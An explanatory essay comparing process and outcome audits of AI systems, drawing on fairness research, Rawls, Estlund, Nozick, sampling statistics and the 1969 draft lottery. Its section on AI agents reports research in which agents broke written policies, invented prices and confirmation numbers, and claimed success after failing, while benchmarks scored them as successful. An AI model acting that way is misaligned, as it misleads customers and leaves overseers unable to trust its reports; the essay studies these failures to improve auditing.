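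Two other disagreements are more informative because nobody engineered them. Wang and colleagues trained models on COMPAS and LSAT with race among the inputs and no fairness penalty, and expected the process to be clearly unfair. Instead, the process-fairness scores were 0.619 and 0.422, well above the threshold, while the outcome gaps were 0.239 and 0.201. An auditor who relied on the outcomes might have concluded that these models based their decisions on race, but the attributions would not have supported that conclusion.

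According to *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, an auditor who finds a fair process and an unequal result can conclude that the unfairness comes from bias in the dataset. This is a useful first guess, but the paper's experiments more or less guaranteed that it would hold, since the researchers varied only the data and the process. In other settings, the inference can fail for at least three reasons.

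A model can enlarge a gap without treating anyone differently because of their group. The labels in the COMPAS data have a gap of 0.132, but the model with the fair process has a gap of 0.261, about twice as large. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of defendants with a long criminal record reoffend, compared with 40 percent of those with a short record. In one group, 70 of 100 defendants have long records, and in the other, 30 of 100 do.

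| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long records | 70 | 30 | |
| Defendants who reoffend | 42 + 12 = 54 | 18 + 28 = 46 | 0.08 |
| Defendants the model expects to reoffend | 70 | 30 | 0.40 |

The model predicts that a defendant will reoffend whenever the chance is above 50 percent, so it labels everyone with a long record as a future reoffender. It treats people with the same record identically, but it turns a gap of 0.08 between the groups' actual reoffending rates into a gap of 0.40 between their predicted rates. Whoever chose to turn probabilities into yes-or-no predictions at 50 percent is partly to blame. If the model had reported the probabilities instead, each group's average would have matched its actual rate.

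The second reason is that "bias in the dataset" here means only that the two groups have different rates of positive labels. More people in group A may have reached the college's cutoff because the test contained questions that favoured them, because their schools prepared them better or because more of them had studied. These explanations call for different remedies, and the scores alone don't show which apply.

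Third, a high GPF<sub>FAE</sub> doesn't prove that the process was fair, because the measure can miss a penalty for something more common in one group, such as career breaks. If it does, an auditor who sees a good process score and goes straight to checking the data will look for the source of the unfairness in the wrong place.

### Equal results from an unfair process

In the college's second round of admissions, one departure from equal treatment cancelled out another difference between the groups. The seven-dataset experiments reproduced this effect in logistic regression models by changing the weight on group membership. As the weight moved in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap in outcomes shrank until two biases nearly offset each other, then grew in the other direction.

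Developers can produce the same result unintentionally. The researchers also trained neural networks with three standard methods for reducing the demographic parity gap. All three reduced it substantially, but the process measure stayed near zero. On COMPAS and LSAT, where ordinary training had produced a fairly even-handed process, these methods made it unfair. The attributions showed that this happened because the models had started to count membership of the disadvantaged group in a person's favour.

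Training for a fair process had a more favourable side effect, cutting the average gap across the seven datasets from 0.191 to 0.122, while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. But COMPAS was again an exception, and its gap rose from 0.239 to 0.261. A company that repairs its process therefore still needs an outcome audit to check whether the repair helped.

Some people would call favouring the disadvantaged group a reasonable correction for biased data, and others would call it discrimination. An outcome audit can't settle this disagreement or even show that it applies, because a gap of zero can come from either equal treatment or two biases that cancel.

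In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) paired each person with the most similar person from the other group who had the same recorded label, then compared the model's predictions and feature attributions for the two. They say a pair shows "hidden procedural bias" when the predictions match but the attributions differ.

On the Adult dataset, a model trained without any fairness constraint had an equalized-odds gap of 0.124, and 67.8 percent of people were in pairs with this kind of hidden bias. A widely used method of constrained training reduced the gap to 0.048 but raised the share to 93.4 percent. Popoola and Sheppard's own method, which also penalises differences in attributions, had a gap of 0.062 and a share of 1.0 percent.

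The rise to 93.4 percent may have happened without the constraint making the model's reasoning worse. A pair counts as hidden bias only if the two predictions agree, so a method that makes more predictions agree will move pairs into this category even if the reasoning doesn't change. On another dataset, German Credit, the unconstrained model had about 69 percent of people in the hidden category and another 24 percent in pairs where both the predictions and the reasoning differed, so the reasoning differed for about 93 percent in total. The fairness methods that Popoola and Sheppard single out had about 90 percent in the hidden category, so they seem to have concealed differences in reasoning that were already there.

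The percentages also depend on how closely the pairs match. Popoola and Sheppard match people only on financial features such as income, so a pair may differ in other ways. Someone who earns $60,000 and someone who earns $62,000 will also get somewhat different attributions, even if the model weighs income identically for everyone. Where to draw the line between "same" and "different" reasoning is therefore a judgement, and the 93.4 percent doesn't measure the share of people who suffered discrimination.

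Related work gives the general finding some support. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) reports that models satisfying similar constraints on outcomes can differ markedly in the explanations for their decisions. *MESD* (2026) compares explanations across combinations of groups such as race and sex. In its experiments, methods designed to make outcomes fairer didn't reduce procedural unfairness.

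### AI agents that succeed by breaking the rules

Such disagreements also occur outside discrimination research. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as changing a booking. Developers often test agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent plays a customer service worker for an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy to follow, and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark mainly scores whether the task ended correctly, for example with the right booking in the database, so it works as an outcome audit.

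Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, added a process audit. They checked whether the agent

- followed the policy,
- described the policy correctly,
- did what it told the customer it had done,
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately,
- respected the customer's instructions, and
- answered the customer's questions.

They call a run a "corrupt success" if the benchmark counted it as a success but the agent failed any of these checks. The table shows three models' success rates before and after the researchers removed corrupt successes.

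| Model | Task | Original success rate | Rate without corrupt successes | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The process audit changes which model looks better. Mistral completed more tasks than Kimi, so a shop using the original scores would pick Mistral, but it would pick Kimi if it excluded successes that involved a violation. Newer models may break fewer rules, but a benchmark that scores only the end state would not show the improvement.

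Consistency fell even more. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times and counted how often a model succeeded in all four. GPT-5 did so on 58 percent of the shop tasks by the original standard and on 24 percent when every run also had to pass the process checks.

Most of the process checks used GPT-5 as a judge, even though it was also one of the models under test. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline task by hand and confirmed between 93.8 and 95.2 percent of them, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the judge rarely invented violations. But the review covered only runs the judge flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

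Some of these violations are arguably bad outcomes that the benchmark did not measure. Mistral often made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. If an agent tells a customer to expect a $300 refund and the airline pays $200, the database may be correct, but the customer still gets a bad result. A broader outcome standard could have caught this. It would not have caught an agent that skipped a required eligibility check for a customer who happened to be eligible, because the result would be correct.

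The process checks also give every violation the same weight. An agent loses credit for a success whether it misdescribed a minor rule or carried out a forbidden transaction. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future, which would require someone to decide how bad each one is.

The outcome audit also had faults. In some tasks, the benchmark did not account for a legitimate way to help the customer, so an agent that used it could fail. In others, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, and this sometimes produced the "correct" final state by accident.

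An agent can also fail while claiming to have succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success" and reports that language models used as judges systematically fail to detect it. An auditor who relied on the agent's closing message could approve the process, but a check of the database would expose the failure. Process auditors therefore need logs of the agent's actions.

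### When the audits agree

When both audits fail, the faulty process may have caused almost all of the bad outcome or only a small part of it. The seven-dataset experiments include both cases. With the same biased data, the LSAT model had a gap of 0.255 under an unfair process and 0.004 under a fair one, so repairing the process would have removed almost the whole gap. For COMPAS, the gaps were 0.284 and 0.261, so the same repair would have corrected a real fault but left most of the gap in place.

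Passing both audits can be just as misleading. A hiring tool that rejects everyone follows its rule perfectly and has equal selection rates across groups. The court that convicts by prime numbers would probably also pass both audits if the outcome standard were equal conviction rates for men and women, since file length has little to do with sex.

Both audits can also miss the same fault. If the process auditor checks only how a hiring tool treats men and women, and the outcome auditor compares only their selection rates, neither will notice that the tool rejects older applicants. Running two audits helps most when the auditors choose their checks separately.

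### Five common faults

The next table applies these results to five faults that an AI system might have.

| Fault | Example | Process audit | Outcome audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody ignored the rule in one case | A manager overrides the cutoff for a friend | Finds it if the auditor examines that case | Almost always misses it, because one decision barely changes a rate |
| The rule is bad | A cutoff excludes people who could do the job | Misses it if everyone followed the rule | Finds it if the standard covers the harm |
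| The inputs are biased | Managers underrate women's work, and the tool learns from their ratings | Misses it unless the specification covers how the company collected the data | May find a gap in selection rates, but can miss the problem if it uses the same ratings as true labels |
| The result is right for the wrong reason | An agent skips an eligibility check, but the customer is eligible | Finds it if the records include the steps taken | Misses it |
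| Harm appears after deployment | A borrower receives a loan and defaults two years later | Misses it unless the procedure requires monitoring and the auditor checks that it took place | Finds it only if the auditor follows people over time |

Both kinds of audit have trouble finding the last fault because the evidence may not exist yet when the audit is done. An auditor who examines a lending model in its first month can check every decision and calculate every approval rate, but the defaults haven't happened yet. Conditions can also change after a good audit. If private tutors learn to coach applicants for the college's test, a cutoff of 70 may stop identifying the best-prepared students, even though the college applies it as before. The college would discover this only by comparing later students' grades with their test scores.

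### Sampling for rare deviations

A process auditor can find a deviation only by looking at a case in which it occurred. This isn't a problem if the auditor can rerun every decision. But if someone has to read each file or conversation, the auditor will usually examine a random sample, which has to be large enough to include rare deviations.

Suppose a deviation affects 1 percent of cases. The chance that a randomly chosen record is clean is 0.99, so the chance that *n* records are all clean is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To have at least a 95 percent chance of finding one or more deviations, the auditor needs

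0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 records. The number rises quickly as deviations become rarer.

| Share of cases affected | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume a very large set of records. If the company has only 1,000 records and 10 contain the deviation, checking 258 is enough, because each clean record the auditor sets aside raises the share of remaining records that contain the deviation.

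If an auditor finds no deviations in a random sample of 299 decisions, deviations probably affect less than 1 percent of cases, but some may remain. If a company makes 10,000 decisions and a manager overrides the rule for a single friend, a sample of that size has only a 3 percent chance of including that decision. To find such a case reliably, the auditor would have to check every decision, or check the overrides if the system logs them.

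An outcome auditor would need far more data to notice a deviation that affects 1 percent of cases. Suppose a tool should select 40 percent of each group, but out of every 100 applicants from group B, someone improperly rejects one whom the rule would have selected. This lowers group B's rate to 39 percent. With a standard test at the 5 percent significance level, the auditor would need about 37,500 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the auditor would know only that the rates differ, whereas a process auditor who found one of the improper rejections could ask who made it.

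The outcome audit is much more efficient at finding a large, widespread difference. The same test needs only about 95 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the college's original rates of 60 and 40 percent. A process auditor could read the files for all of those decisions and find no mistakes.

The calculation for the process audit also assumes that the auditor recognises every deviation in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, a deviation that affects 1 percent of cases is as hard to find as one that affects 0.5 percent, and the required sample rises from 299 to 598. The sample must be random too, because the auditor can't draw any conclusion about the other records if the company chooses which 299 to hand over.

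## Does a purely procedural target permit an outcome audit?

The outcome auditor could fail the college because equal admission rates are a standard that doesn't depend on the college's cutoff. A purely procedural target provides no such standard. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 citizens to vote on what its assistant should do when users want its opinion on a contested moral question. Under policy A, the assistant gives an opinion. Under policy B, it sets out the main arguments and leaves the user to decide. The developer announces in advance that whichever policy wins a properly run vote will be the right one, and B wins by 540 votes to 460.

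An auditor later surveys the assistant's users and finds that 70 percent of them dislike B. There is a short argument that this doesn't show a missed target:

1. An outcome audit scores results against an independent standard, which someone can state without referring to the procedure that produced the results.
2. A purely procedural target has no independent standard. A result is right if it came from a fair procedure that people actually carried out.
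3. An outcome audit therefore has nothing in the target to score results against.
4. So a bad score cannot by itself show that the system missed its target.

The survey may still matter. The developer might hold a second vote because of it, or might have promised separately to keep users happy. A discrimination law would also set its own standard, so the assistant could meet its target and still break the law. A strange result could also be evidence that the vote was rigged, although 70 percent of users could dislike the winner of an honest vote.

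In their notation for trials, Cangiotti and Loi write J for what a person deserves and U for what the person gets, so a verdict is wrong when U differs from J. They leave pure procedural justice out of their proof because it doesn't define just outcomes before the procedure takes place. In the citizens' vote, U is policy B and there is no J. The vote's error rate is therefore undefined rather than zero, and a developer's claim that its vote had never produced a wrong result would be uninformative.

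### Independent of which procedure?

Premise 2 depends on what "independent" means. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, a 1997 essay on why democratic decisions have authority, Estlund calls a standard procedure-independent if it is logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the outcome. The standard may still refer to some other procedure, including an imaginary one.

This excludes some targets that sound purely procedural. Suppose the developer had defined the right policy as the one citizens would choose after a discussion among equals with full information and unlimited time. That discussion is hypothetical, so its conclusion does not depend on the vote that took place. The vote could therefore choose the wrong policy, just as a trial can reach the wrong verdict. The democratic theorist Joshua Cohen wrote that outcomes are legitimate if and only if free and equal people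 would agree to them after reasoned discussion, and that real institutions should mirror this ideal. Estlund interprets Cohen's ideal discussion as a standard that real discussions may fail to meet.

An auditor can also compare the assistant's replies with policy B. If the assistant gives its own opinion in 200 of 1,000 sampled conversations, it is not reliably following B. But B counts as the right policy only because it won, so it is not a standard independent of the procedure. The comparison checks whether the developer carried out the procedure's last step, making the assistant follow the winning policy.

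### What each audit can establish

An alignment target can follow any of Rawls's three models. A system that adds a column of figures has a perfect target, because there is a correct total and a method that always finds it. A system that summarises contracts has an imperfect target, because a summary can be accurate or inaccurate, but no method guarantees an accurate one. The assistant in the example has a purely procedural target.

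| Target | Process audit passes | Process audit fails | Outcome audit passes | Outcome audit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The result is right | The result may still be right | The result is right | The result is wrong, so somebody departed from the procedure or one of its assumptions was false |
| Imperfect | The result is likely to be right, if the procedure is a good one | The result may be right or wrong | The result is right, perhaps by luck | The result is wrong, but everyone may have followed the procedure |
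| Pure | The result is fair, if the procedure was fair | The result has no claim to be fair | Nothing about the target | Nothing about the target, by itself |

Even a perfect procedure relies on assumptions. If the slices of Rawls's cake are unequal, the person who cut it may have cut badly or may not have wanted a large slice. Similarly, an auditor who finds a wrong total can conclude that either the program didn't run as specified or the input was faulty.

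Under an imperfect target, a wrong result doesn't show that anyone breached the procedure. A court can convict an innocent person after a careful and proper trial. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice, in which the injustice comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances and "no human fault". Similarly, if a contract summariser is accurate 95 percent of the time when it runs exactly as designed, about 500 of every 10,000 summaries will be bad without any breach of procedure. An auditor who treated each of these as misconduct would wrongly accuse many engineers.

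Those 500 errors are still a reason to look for a better summariser. Rawls says the theory of trials studies which rules of evidence and procedure best reach correct verdicts, consistent with the law's other aims. Under an imperfect target, an outcome audit can therefore show that a procedure is bad even if everyone follows it. The citizens' vote has no error rate, so nobody can criticise it for choosing the wrong policy too often.

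### The procedure must actually take place

When the target is purely procedural, only a process audit can check whether it was met, and that audit has to cover both the procedure's design and how it was carried out. Rawls insisted that a fair procedure makes a result fair only if people actually follow it. A mathematician could confirm from the formula alone that the housing office's lottery for two flats gave each of six applicants a one-in-three chance. If a clerk skipped the draw and gave the flats to applicants 3 and 6 because he liked them, the formula would still be fair and the lottery could have produced the same result, but the other four applicants would have had no chance.

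With Rawls's fair bets, an auditor can check from the rules of the game that the expected gain is zero. But to check whether the players joined voluntarily and whether anyone cheated, the auditor needs evidence from the particular session.

To save money, a developer might ask a language model to predict how each of the 1,000 citizens would vote, then adopt the predicted winner, B, without holding the vote. Even if every prediction were correct, the result would not meet a purely procedural target, because no one voted. If the developer replied that the citizens would have chosen B anyway, it would be changing the target to "whatever the citizens would choose", which is independent of the prediction procedure. An auditor could test the result against this new target by holding the vote.

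The procedure must actually be carried out, which also limits what anyone can do after a failed process audit. A court that discovers a trial broke the rules may be able to establish from other evidence that the defendant was innocent, and correct the verdict. But when the US State Department discovered that its visa draw wasn't random, it had to run the draw again, because there were no "right" winners for an investigation to find.

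### Why not flip a coin?

Estlund gives a reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that a purely procedural target is sensible. On the view he calls Fair Proceduralism, democratic decisions are legitimate because majority rule is a fair procedure. But if people disagree about two options, flipping a coin is also fair, and he says that "Nothing could be fairer". Few people would accept a tax system chosen by coin flip, so if they would accept one chosen by vote, fairness can't be the whole reason.

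Adding a public debate before the decision doesn't obviously help. Estlund describes a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which citizens discuss the options and someone then picks one at random from those that still have at least one supporter. In a second vote on the assistant, 900 citizens might prefer A, 99 might prefer B, and one might prefer policy C, under which the assistant changes the subject.

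| Method | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Let a randomly chosen citizen decide | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Post-Deliberative Coin Flip | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Everyone had the same opportunity to argue, and the coin flip puts nobody at a disadvantage for holding an unpopular view. Someone who finds the last row absurd must value something besides this kind of fairness.

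Estlund thinks that defending debate on the grounds that it lets the better arguments win gives up on pure procedure. If a procedure favours better reasons, those reasons must be better by some standard that doesn't come from the procedure, and results that reflect them will tend to meet the same standard. A defender of public debate therefore has to choose between fairness alone, which a coin flip can provide, and a standard that would make an outcome audit possible, at least in principle.

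A proceduralist can reply that a vote tends to select the policy most people think best, while a coin flip ignores their opinions. This is a good reason to vote, and it doesn't depend on any claim about which policy really is best. But it does permit a limited outcome audit. People have opinions before they vote, so an auditor could ask the same citizens privately which policy they preferred and compare their answers with the count. This would check whether the vote recorded majority opinion, not whether the majority was right.

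Another reply is that chance is an acceptable way to decide when no one has a better claim. A coin toss can settle which team starts a football match, and a lottery is a reasonable way to allocate two flats among six equally eligible families. People object to deciding by chance when the options or candidates differ in merit. *Measuring the right thing* gives the example of an employer who hires by lottery, which may satisfy demographic parity but "feels far from fair" because it ignores how good the applicants are.

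On this reply, Estlund's objection does not refute the numbered argument, which only describes what follows if a target is purely procedural. The objection limits when anyone should adopt such a target. If one way of answering moral questions is better than another, the developer with the vote has an imperfect target and has mislabelled it as purely procedural.

Estlund's position, Epistemic Proceduralism, requires a procedure to be fair and better than random at finding right answers. The procedure must also be defensible as the best of this kind in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept. A law made by such a procedure can be legitimate even if it is wrong. Estlund rejects the view that only correct decisions are legitimate, partly because nearly half the voters may think a majority decision is incorrect, and on that view they would have to deny that it binds them. He also rejects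 rule by experts, because reasonable citizens needn't surrender their moral judgement to anyone.

Someone auditing the outcomes of democratic decisions would face the same difficulties. They could try to score a hundred past decisions for how just they were, but the citizens who disagreed about the decisions would also disagree about the scores. Estlund was writing about laws, which a state enforces. People can stop using an assistant, so a policy for one probably needs less justification, and fairness alone may be enough for a developer where it wouldn't be for a legislature.

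### Distributions with a history

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave proceduralists some support in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. He opposed end-state principles, which judge a distribution by its numbers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the dispute with three ways of dividing income among three people, here called Alice, Bob and Carol.

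| Distribution | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

A utilitarian principle selects D2 because it has the highest total, and an egalitarian principle selects D1 because it is the most equal. Rawls's difference principle also selects D1, because its lowest income is higher than in the others. Suppose that in D2, Alice is Bob's slave and Carol is his overseer. In D1, Bob and Carol exploit Alice like a slave for one week a month, and in D3, Alice is free. These facts obviously matter, but an auditor could not discover them from the income figures alone.

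The example is less damaging to Rawls than it looks, because he applies the difference principle only within institutions that already guarantee equal liberty, which rules out slavery before anyone compares incomes. He also thought that whether one distribution of goods among particular people is better than another has no answer when asked in the abstract.

Nozick's best-known example starts with whatever distribution of income seems fair. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. An outcome auditor who used the original distribution as the standard would pass the distribution before the season and fail it afterwards. A process auditor who examined every ticket sale would find that a million people had each willingly spent 25 cents. Nozick concluded that the standard was at fault. An egalitarian could answer that large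 fortunes change the conditions under which people make their next bargains, so a series of harmless sales can still lead to an unfair outcome.

Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, argues that "time-slice" principles, which assess a distribution at a single moment, have a major problem, but that not all patterned principles are of this kind. A patterned principle requires people's shares to vary with some feature, such as effort. An auditor with years of work records could score wages against effort, and this standard would be independent of the bargaining that set the wages. The slavery example is therefore an objection only to outcome audits that use too little information. Premise 2 needs the stronger claim that no pattern is the right one, however much history it includes.

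Nozick's theory would also be hard to use in a process audit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never formulated his principles for acquiring property, transferring it and correcting past injustices. A process auditor would therefore have no specification to check the records against.

The encyclopedia also gives a counterexample to judging things purely by their history. In it, aggressors take over a government apparatus that others built through years of murder and plunder, then have a sincere change of heart and use it only to protect people's rights. It seems we should judge this government mainly by how it behaves now. Someone could defend an assistant in the same way if its policy came from a rigged vote but had served users well for years. A purely procedural target doesn't allow this defence, which is a reason to hesitate before adopting one.

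### Outcomes in the choice of a procedure

People need a reason to prefer one procedure to another, and that reason often involves results. For example, a bet can be judged by its expected gain, which is an average over possible results. If a player wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails, the expected gain is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = 0, so the bet is fair. A player who makes 100 such bets has about a 3 percent chance of losing $20 or more, but would have no grounds for complaint. If tails cost $1.10, the expected gain would be −5 cents, and the bet would be unfair even to a player who happened to win. The standard applies to the rules and not to any player's final balance, so it doesn't undermine the numbered argument.

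Rawls thought that the distribution of income could be a matter of pure procedural justice only against a background of just institutions. He compared several views of what that background must include, and the more demanding ones would require an auditor to examine outcomes. Under the system he calls natural liberty, everyone has the same legal right to compete for any position in a free market, and an auditor could check much of this by reading the law. A more demanding view adds fair equality of opportunity, so an auditor would have to compare how children of rich and poor parents fare when they are equally talented. Rawls's own view adds the difference principle, so the auditor would also have to estimate how the worst-off group would fare under other institutions.

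Each addition gives an outcome auditor more to examine, but none of them makes a particular person's income right or wrong in itself. Rawls wanted people to judge the arrangement of institutions, and considered it a mistake to require every transaction, viewed in isolation, to be just. His theory therefore has independent standards for institutions and lets pure procedure settle who gets what within them. The developer's equivalent might be a requirement that rich and poor citizens have the same chance of being among the 1,000 voters. An auditor could show with figures that they didn't, which would make the vote unfair but would not show that A was the better policy.

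*Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* is a harder case. It is inspired by pure procedural justice, but adds fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle so that the procedure doesn't permit "too much". Rawls used a similar phrase for a different problem, which he solved by requiring that the procedure actually be carried out.

The paper denies that its two requirements are standalone criteria for predictions, but it uses predicted outcomes to choose its reference points, the fixed values that replace people's own data. It also uses results to detect violations of the difference principle by earlier methods. It counts the people whom every method rejects and those whom every method accepts, and finds that the disadvantaged group does proportionally worse in both counts. It also compares approval rates and reports that a rival method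 lowered women's already low approval rate.

These are outcome standards for the design of a procedure, much like the difference principle in Rawls's own theory. The account is less purely procedural than Rawls's gambling example for another reason. The method's main test involves predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, and each prediction is right or wrong depending on the person's actual income, regardless of the procedure that produced it.

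If results alone justify a procedure, the process audit may be redundant. *Measuring the right thing* asks when it makes sense to split one concept into two. It imagines dividing justice into "a-justice", for decision procedures whose names start with A to M, and "b-justice", for the rest. Nobody would learn anything by measuring the two separately. If a just procedure is just one that usually leads to good results, measuring the procedure as well as the results is equally pointless.

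The two measures merge easily, as in the paper's suggestion that procedural fairness in hiring might translate into accuracy, measured by whether the selected candidates perform well in the job. This measures results, so an auditor who already knew how the candidates had performed would learn nothing more about fairness, in this sense, by checking the steps that selected them. With the citizens' vote, by contrast, the auditor could know everything about how the assistant behaves and still not know whether its policy was fair.

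### Fixed limits with a free choice inside them

An alignment target can combine fixed limits on results with a pure procedure that decides everything the limits leave open. This structure follows Rawls, who thought that any outcome of a just system is also just, at least while it stays within a certain range.

Suppose there is a vote on how the assistant should handle medical questions. The developer sets one limit in advance: refusal rates in English and Spanish may not differ by more than 5 percentage points. Tests of three proposed policies give these figures.

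| Policy | Refusals in English | Refusals in Spanish | Gap | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer everything, with a warning | 2% | 3% | 1 point | Yes |
| 2. Answer general questions only | 30% | 34% | 4 points | Yes |
| 3. Refuse if the user seems distressed | 12% | 21% | 9 points | No |

The limit is an independent standard, because anyone can state it without mentioning the vote. An outcome auditor can therefore fail policy 3 even if it wins by a landslide. But the auditor can't rank policies 1 and 2, because the developer left that choice to the voters. If policy 2 wins, its 4-point gap doesn't make it a worse result than policy 1 would have been.

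An assistant's score can improve while it misses its target. Suppose policy 2 wins, but a manager quietly installs policy 1 instead. The assistant no longer meets its target, yet the gap falls from 4 points to 1, which an outcome auditor might report as progress. Only a process audit can establish that the target was missed.

Let *L* be the set of results within the limits and *p* the result that a fair procedure actually produced. The assistant's policy *x* meets the target if *x* is in *L* and *x* = *p*. The outcome audit tests whether *x* is in *L*, and the process audit tests whether *x* = *p*.

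| | The developer adopts the winner of a fair vote | The developer rigs or ignores the vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap of 5 points or less** | Target met | Target missed, and only the process audit can establish it |
| **Gap of more than 5 points** | Target missed, and only the outcome audit can establish it | Target missed, and either audit can establish it |

The outcome audit can establish more when the limits are tighter. If the developer allowed a gap of 10 points, all three policies would qualify and the outcome audit could not distinguish between them. With a limit of 2 points, only policy 1 would qualify, so the outcome audit alone could identify the right policy. The developer could still hold a vote, but the citizens would have nothing to decide. A developer who advertises a public vote should therefore publish the limits too, so that people can see how much the vote could change.

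The developer could also test each policy and remove policy 3 from the ballot before anyone votes. Enforcing the limit would then be a step in the procedure, which a process auditor could check. An outcome audit would still be necessary, because tests before launch can be wrong. Policy 2 might show a gap of 4 points in testing and 7 points with real users, even if the developer tested it carefully and counted every vote correctly. The target is therefore an imperfect one with respect to the limit, since a breach can occur without anyone being at fault.

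Somebody also has to choose the limit. If an earlier public vote set it at 5 points, an auditor can use that limit to judge the later vote on medical questions, because it doesn't depend on the later vote's result. But if the earlier vote was purely procedural, no outcome audit can show that 5 was the wrong number.

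## What can results reveal about a process when no result is wrong in itself?

When an audit's target is purely procedural, an auditor can't mark a result as wrong but can use it as evidence of what people did. If a roulette wheel stops on 17 ten times in a row, nobody can say which numbers should have come up, but the casino should have the wheel examined. An auditor who reasons this way is doing a process audit, using results as evidence alongside logs and interviews.

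The reasoning depends on a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible result if everyone follows the procedure. If the actual result is very improbable under that distribution, it is evidence against the claim that everyone followed the procedure.

### A lottery with 1,000 entrants

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B enter a lottery. The organisers promise to draw 100 winners at random, and 70 of the winners come from group A.

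In a random draw, the expected number of winners from group A is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the expected number, is

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 900/999) ≈ 4.75

The last fraction is there because nobody can win twice, which makes the results vary slightly less. The actual result is 20/4.75 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations from the expected number. One group or the other would take at least 70 places in only about one in 31,000 honest draws.

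This is a strong reason to investigate, but the chance that the draw was honest may be much higher than one in 31,000. Suppose someone rigs one lottery in every 10,000, and rigging always produces a result this uneven. Out of a million lotteries, 100 would be rigged and about 32 honest ones would be just as uneven, so roughly a quarter of the suspicious results would come from honest draws. The auditor might also find that the entry list was different from the one announced. If group A had made up 700 of the 1,000 entrants, 70 winners would be the expected number.

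The calculation also doesn't show that the wrong people won. Even if the auditor proves that the software favoured group A, there is no list of rightful winners to restore. The organisers could move 20 places from group A to group B, but they would then be choosing winners by group, which they promised not to do. They would also be imposing an exact 50–50 split, which honest draws produce only about 8 percent of the time. The remedy is to draw again, as the State Department did with its diversity visa lottery.

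American courts use similar reasoning about juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Justice Blackmun considered whether Texas had rebutted an initial showing of discrimination against Mexican Americans in the selection of grand jurors. According to LexPlug's *Castaneda v. Partida Case Brief*, a significant statistical disparity over a significant period can be enough to make such a showing, which the state must then answer. The state can still win if it rebuts the showing.

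In *Hanson Joseph Boykins v. Ross Maggio, Jr.*, a federal appeals court applied the calculation to lists for grand jury service. Of the 670 people on the lists, 79 were black, while random selection would have produced about 93. The difference was 1.56 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

No agreed number of standard deviations separates suspicion from proof. In a 1972 case from Louisiana, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had never announced mathematical standards for jury discrimination cases. *Representative Cross Section* (2026) argues that courts should combine standard deviations with measures of the size of the disparity, particularly where a minority is small. If a group makes up 4 percent of a community and none of the jury pool, the gap is only 4 percentage points, even though the group is entirely absent. That absence is about 2 standard deviations from the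 expected number in a pool of 100 people and about 6.5 in a pool of 1,000.

### The 1969 draft lottery

The best-known case of this kind is the lottery that decided which young Americans the government would conscript first during the Vietnam War. Local draft boards had previously had wide discretion, and poor men and black men were among those conscripted at higher rates, according to *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019). In November 1969 President Nixon ordered the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, to establish a "random selection sequence".

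On December 1, 1969, officials and young volunteers drew 366 capsules, each containing one date, from a glass bowl on live television. Men born on the first date drawn, September 14, received draft number 1, and men born on the last, June 8, received 366. The government called men in numerical order and eventually reached number 195.

Nobody deserves to be drafted because of his birthday, so no order of dates in the 1970 draft lottery was wrong in itself. But if the order was random, each month's average draft number should be close to 183.5. Johnson and colleagues take the actual averages from *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971), the main statistical analysis of the lottery.

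| Month | Average draft number | Month | Average draft number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

The average draft number is above 183.5 for every month in the first half of the year and below it for every month in the second half. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed the pattern within about two weeks. Only five of December's 31 dates escaped the call, according to *Draft lottery (1969)*, compared with about 14 expected in a fair lottery.

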